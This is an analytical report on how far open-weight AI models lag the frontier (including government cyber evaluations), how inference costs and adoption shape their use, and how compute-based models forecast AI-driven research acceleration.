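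The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step simulation, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

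AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks have no defenders to notice and stop an attack, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company.

The table shows what ratio of training compute would explain each lag if g were 6.

| Measurement | Lag | Ratio of leader's to follower's compute |
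|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lenient standard | 4 months | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, higher score required | 6 months | 2.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | 1.8 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Almost 7 months | 2.8 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | 8 months | 3.3 |

Even the eight-month lag implies a ratio of only about three, so whichever test is used, it is still unclear how followers with much less compute keep so close.

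A short lag does not mean that followers will soon reach the current best. The lag is measured from the date when the leaders were as good as the open models are now. If the leaders then make a sudden jump, the lag stays the same at first, but followers have further to go. A calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, as high as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

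In cyber, such a jump had occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains AISI had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. A week later, however, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but got full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The evaluation was preliminary and based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on this benchmark alone.

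By October the lag in cyber had not shortened. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

### When a capability reaches a home computer

Many of the best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB even when compressed. Small models reach the same abilities later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for one consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less. A copy of its text on Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months for models of up to 40 billion parameters on a card costing under $2,500.

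Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The benchmarks don't measure how much work one card can do. At half a byte per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model takes up 20 GB, and the KV cache has to fit in the card's remaining memory. One person can chat with such a model on one card, but running hundreds of agents with long histories takes a data centre. The estimate is also more than a year old and may not apply to the small models of late 2026.

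Home computers matter more for controlling misuse than their total capacity suggests. A government can inspect data centres or ask cloud companies who their customers are, but it has no comparable way to supervise everyone who owns a gaming computer.

### Cheaper tokens and expensive answers

Running a model of a given quality has become much cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis data on the cost of running whole benchmarks, found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year in subjects including mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms, but states that much of the recent progress on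 difficult benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. A new best result may therefore cost more than the previous best did when it was new.

A task costs the user the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Government tests show that the gap between two models' prices per token can differ from the gap between their costs per task. In AISI's network simulations, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 71-fold difference. On short tasks that both models always solved, the cost was $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with V4 Pro, a 45-fold difference. V4 Pro may therefore have used about 60 per cent more tokens per task, unless the two kinds of test differed in how much text the models could read from a cache. With GLM-5.2,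 the gap was larger per task. Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 for 100 million tokens and 2.5 times as much per task.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro's output tokens were 23 per cent cheaper, but its new input tokens cost more than twice as much. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost per task ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to which model does a job more cheaply.

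A model can also spread widely while its best performance still takes a lot of compute. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. At those rates, one success takes an average of ten attempts with Kimi K3 and about one and a half with the closed models. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate, but someone with free weights might still need several times as much compute for the same result.

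The lag formula also applies to the cost of answers. Suppose a result takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary answer. If the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, that result will cost as much in two to three years as an ordinary answer does now. Until then, mainly people with large budgets or very valuable problems will pay for it. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers can keep an advantage even when everyone's models are equally good, because they can run more instances or faster ones.

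Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Few people would pay that much for help with an email, but a criminal or an intelligence agency could easily pay it for a working attack.

### From access to use

Once a capable model is cheap, companies still have to find uses for it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found that AI agents accounted for a single-digit percentage of activity in nearly all business functions. They conclude that intelligence is not the bottleneck in most applications. A company also has to redesign its work, decide who has authority over the results, make its own data usable and overcome resistance from people who prefer the old arrangement.

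They give the example of a tax authority that wants to find fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and pick out anomalies, but the authority has to justify each adverse decision in law, and the taxpayer can appeal. A better model would find somewhat more fraud without shortening the appeals. They think such constraints matter much more than replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one. If so, the lag of open-weight models matters little to most companies.

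Their historical example is the HITECH Act, under which the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 to digitise hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the records and about a quarter with patients. This is better evidence about the benefits of digital records than about the speed of adoption, since doctors evidently did use them. The low figure for AI agents may be because companies are slow to reorganise, but it may also be because agents make too many mistakes or cost too much to run on long tasks.

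Spending on the newest models is harder to reconcile with the argument. Customers pay about 22 times as much per output token for Claude Opus 4.6 as for MiniMax's M2.5, so a better model is evidently worth a great deal to them. Anthropic also told investors that it expected its revenue to more than double in the second quarter of 2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that programming may be an exception, but call it a small part of the economy. The argument and the spending are compatible if a few kinds of work gain a lot from each new model while most offices have yet to use the old ones.

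Development that needs fewer resources can help with some organisational obstacles. Tucker and colleagues describe a team inside a large organisation, such as a government agency, that has data but no support from management. If a working prototype takes less data to build, the team can demonstrate its value before asking for a budget. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups that get access to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are broader.

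Attackers face fewer of these obstacles. A small group that wants to break into computers needs no approval from a legal department and can discard failed attempts. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare by using the better models to find and repair weaknesses. That lag of four to seven months is short for a hospital or government department that has to test every software update before installing it. In the Firefox case, Mozilla's developers had already fixed the faults, but the updates had not yet reached users.

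## Building and testing models that forecast AI from its resources

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how quickly the leading models improve. Several groups try to forecast this from what developers put into AI, mainly money, chips and researchers. They multiply spending by the amount of computation each dollar buys, adjust for better algorithms, and use the result to estimate what models will be able to do and then how much work they will do. If some of that work is AI research, the forecast includes a feedback loop, and small changes in the assumptions can change the prediction from steady progress to explosive progress.

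### From spending to research

Forecasts usually start with T, the compute used in the largest training run. T equals the money spent on the run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, and analysts can estimate both factors fairly well from company accounts and chip prices. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but warn that data on models released since 2024 are scarce.

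Let A be the factor by which better algorithms have cut the calculation needed for a given result since some base year. Effective compute is then

E = A × T.

For an old model, analysts can measure A directly. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. For the newest models, analysts usually infer A by taking the rise in capability, subtracting what the extra training compute would explain, and crediting the rest to algorithms. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from threefold to tenfold a year.

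That range matters a great deal. If T grows fourfold a year, effective compute takes 3.7 years to grow 10,000-fold when A grows threefold a year, 2.5 years when A grows tenfold a year, and 5.6 years when A grows by 30 per cent a year.

Multiplying A by T also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A catches up with T. After that, the models of a developer that could not get more chips would stop improving, even if its researchers kept finding better algorithms.

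The next step converts effective compute into capability, usually with a curve fitted to past models. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, which is close to a straight line on a log scale over many orders of magnitude. Forecasters assume that this trend will continue and that a given score will correspond to the ability to do particular jobs, a link nobody has measured.

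Capability and the number of instances together determine how much work AI can do. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more instances. This figure combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Running more instances also doesn't help with tasks that the model can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats better technology as having two separate effects on research, letting each chip do more of the work that AI can already do and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

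To close the loop, a model needs a rule for how research improves algorithms. A common one is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where F is research effort and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the discoveries, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower percentage gains. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found φ to be well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research.

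### Thinking and experiments

Research effort F has at least two ingredients. Somebody has to think of ideas and write the code, and somebody has to run experiments on chips. Economists often combine such ingredients with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of labor, human or AI, and a is the weight on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. They are complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery, when σ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1.

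Give the two equal weights, set both to 1, and then increase labor tenfold while K stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.8.

At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and

F = (½ + ½ × √10)² = 4.3.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | About 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

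AI labor runs on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock has to divide it between thinking and experiments. Suppose it has no human researchers and starts with half its chips on each, and better software then lets each chip do ten times as much thinking. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, is 0.5, the laboratory does best to cut thinking to 24 per cent of its chips and give the rest to experiments, which raises its output 2.3-fold. Even unlimited improvement in AI labor could only quadruple output in this case. If σ is 2, the laboratory does best to put 91 per cent of its chips into thinking, and its output rises 5.5-fold.

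The same improvement in AI labor can therefore call for opposite decisions, depending on σ. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase is consistent with a move towards thinking, but the share probably started very small, and coding agents had only recently become good enough to be worth running.

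### The dispute over the compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for an intelligence explosion, which they define as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they think is possible on the existing evidence. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

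They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, then compute and staff must be easy to substitute for each other. This estimate of σ was 2.58. A second version replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a leading model. The estimate was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra staff are useless without more experiments. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as leading models grew.

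Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but the ratio of research to training compute is still very uncertain.

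People who expect no serious bottleneck argue that more labor can get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments carefully and running them on a small scale. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Sceptics answer that ideas eventually have to work at full size. Better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size tests a laboratory can run, because they improve the experiment and the leading model in the same proportion. A laboratory whose research compute equals one training run can run one full-size test before the improvement and still only one after it. To escape this limit, AIs doing the research would have to be better than people at extrapolating from small experiments.

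Both sides can also overstate what follows from a σ below 1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a forecast discussed below, uses a central value for ρ of about −0.15, or a σ of 0.87. With equal weights, research could then speed up about a hundredfold before a shortage of experiments prevented further gains. At σ = 0.5, the shortage would limit the speedup almost immediately.

Progress may also stall because AI helps with only part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that

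1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both start at 1 and AI improves only the second, a hundredfold gain there does not quite double the total. They call this a "growth spurt", which could look for a while like the start of an explosion.

### The main models

The models below differ mainly in how they estimate the distance to powerful AI and in which feedback loops they include. Most forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) or some earlier milestone. AGI is usually defined as AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as a human professional.

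Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He drew on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and on how intelligence varies with brain size, which he called weak evidence. With his best-guess inputs, the transition would take about 12 years through human investment alone, or five if AI also sped up software research, chip research and the economy. When he varied all the inputs at random, the median was three years and the middle 80 per cent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

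Davidson's model allows that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow software progress, but it leaves out data and delays in deploying AI. The main objection is that all its results depend on the distance, which is a guess. Davidson also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two and a half years, which turned out to be much too slow.

*GATE* combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth, in which investment responds to expected returns. Automation raises output, and higher output pays for more chips. The model also includes adjustment costs, so each unit of new capacity costs more when expansion is faster. The weak point is again the estimate of how much compute AGI will require, which GATE derives from estimates of how much computation the brain needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that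 benchmark trends are now better evidence.

The AI Futures model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and extrapolates them to full automation of coding. The second stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage AI does all the research, and the outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an initial acceleration that fades until more compute is available. Its developers say that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

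The date depends heavily on one of those guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that a single parameter can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, and it is very hard to estimate from data on short tasks. For example, 11 doublings take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If the first doubling takes five months, the total is 55 months when every doubling takes the same time, 34 when each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 93 when each takes 10 per cent more.

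Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use task length. Research output is

R = (H / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where H is human labor, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated and C is compute. People concentrate on whatever AI can't do, so automating 99 per cent of tasks makes labor on the rest a hundred times as dense. But Kwa's ranges put α somewhere near 0.2, and 100^0.2 is only 2.5. Growth in compute accounts for more of the increase in research output than labor does, which may be why changing the share assigned to labor barely moves the date.

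METR's simpler model gives dates similar to those of the AI Futures model, and Kwa takes this as a sign that the conclusions hold in a simpler model. They do hold when the structure is simplified, but the agreement is weaker evidence for the dates themselves, because he took his parameter ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project.

Cunningham and colleagues do not forecast a date. They ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. Their condition is

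r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. Acceleration would therefore become self-sustaining if each point increased research effort by at least 15 per cent.

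Nobody has measured u properly. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which had gained 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point. It would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

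The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's comparison of leading models implies, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. If they improve tenfold, it falls to about 7 per cent. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, those points would have been worth 19 per cent each. In the other direction, Amdahl's law limits what faster coding can add, because coding is only part of research. The calculation leaves out the slower loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips.

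The table gives the central results. They are hard to compare directly because the milestones differ.

| Model | Milestone | Central result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures | Full automation of coding | Late 2030 with one author's inputs, which he adjusts to mid-2032 |
| METR's simpler model | 99 per cent of AI research automated | 2032 |
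| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | Not yet under way |

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI based on compute predate language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless considers this method's record surprisingly good, because Moravec and a few others who counted operations per second expected AGI much sooner than most of their contemporaries.

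The best-documented failure is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Davidson built on and which gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, judges its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. The retrospective, as quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms improved by about 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by less than four and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of a single image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

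The "twenty years" compares Cotra's date with newer forecasts, so it does not yet measure the date's error against actual events. It is still useful to know that forecasters did well on the inputs they could count but badly on the one they had to infer. With updated data, Davidson's own model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*AI 2027*, the scenario for which Dean estimated the number of running copies, allows a more detailed test because it contains numerical predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion,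 slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The overall grade depends on how one combines the measures. The mean across individual predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. Its staff graded the scenario they had written, though they published each prediction and its result. The grading leaves a lot of room for judgement. On METR's task lengths, for example, progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of their original model, but only two-thirds as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

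These results are better evidence about compute and capability than about the feedback loop. AI systems did little research on their own in 2025, so forecasts of explosive growth and of steady growth could both have fitted that year. For the same reason, Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier data.

### When more compute does not mean a better model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the better model but probably took less compute to train, though OpenAI has not published the training compute for either. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very uncertain. It adds that outsiders generally believe GPT-5 was developed from the base model behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

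Similarly, the company with more compute does not always have the better model. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index the following June. Grok 4 scored below GPT-5, although its training run was probably much larger. *AI 2027* had imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the actual lead among the top American companies was between zero and two months.

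Defenders of compute-based models have good replies to much of this criticism. The models forecast a trend over years, and two releases six months apart can depart from that trend without refuting it. A count of pretraining FLOP also leaves out compute that a developer can use for reinforcement learning, experiments that improve the training recipe, or longer reasoning for each answer. Because laboratories learn from one another, total compute may predict how fast the whole field advances better than it predicts which laboratory leads.

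Another common reply is that GPT-5 had better algorithms, so its effective compute was higher. This is probably true, but it is harder to test. If each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, the recent rise of 14 points a year implies that effective compute grew almost ninefold a year. If the largest training run had not grown, algorithms would have to account for the entire increase, which is near the top of the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. Analysts who calculate A from whatever training compute fails to explain will always find an A large enough, so their model can't be proved wrong and can't predict the next surprise.

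### What a good test would need

A test needs forecasts recorded in advance, with probabilities attached and no later adjustment of the parameters. A survey by the AI Digest collected such forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. The respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, compared with an actual score of 81 per cent, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. A single verdict that progress was "fast" or "slow" would have hidden these opposite errors.

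A model with 33 parameters should also predict better than a straight line through past scores on a capabilities index, particularly when the growth of compute changes. Otherwise, its complexity isn't justified. A period in which chip supply slowed would be an especially informative test. If capability kept rising at the old rate, training compute would matter less than these models assume.

Most of the missing data are inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI used for research. They found no public figures for the last of these. They also want estimates of algorithmic progress at several scales. Training models with old and new methods, in both small and large runs, would measure A without inferring it from the capabilities the forecast is supposed to explain.

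To estimate the elasticity σ, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare what they achieve. This would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead would cost less, and the cheapest option would be for the laboratory to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but based on experience of making this trade-off every week.

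Measuring the strength of the feedback loop requires a different experiment. A laboratory could give some of its research teams a new model and leave others with one that scores three points lower. The first group should get about 30 per cent more research done if each point adds 9 per cent, or about 50 per cent more at the 15 per cent threshold. Telling those two results apart would take many teams and a broader measure of research output than lines of code. The laboratory would also have to repeat the experiment regularly, because the value of a point probably rises as AI takes on more of the work.
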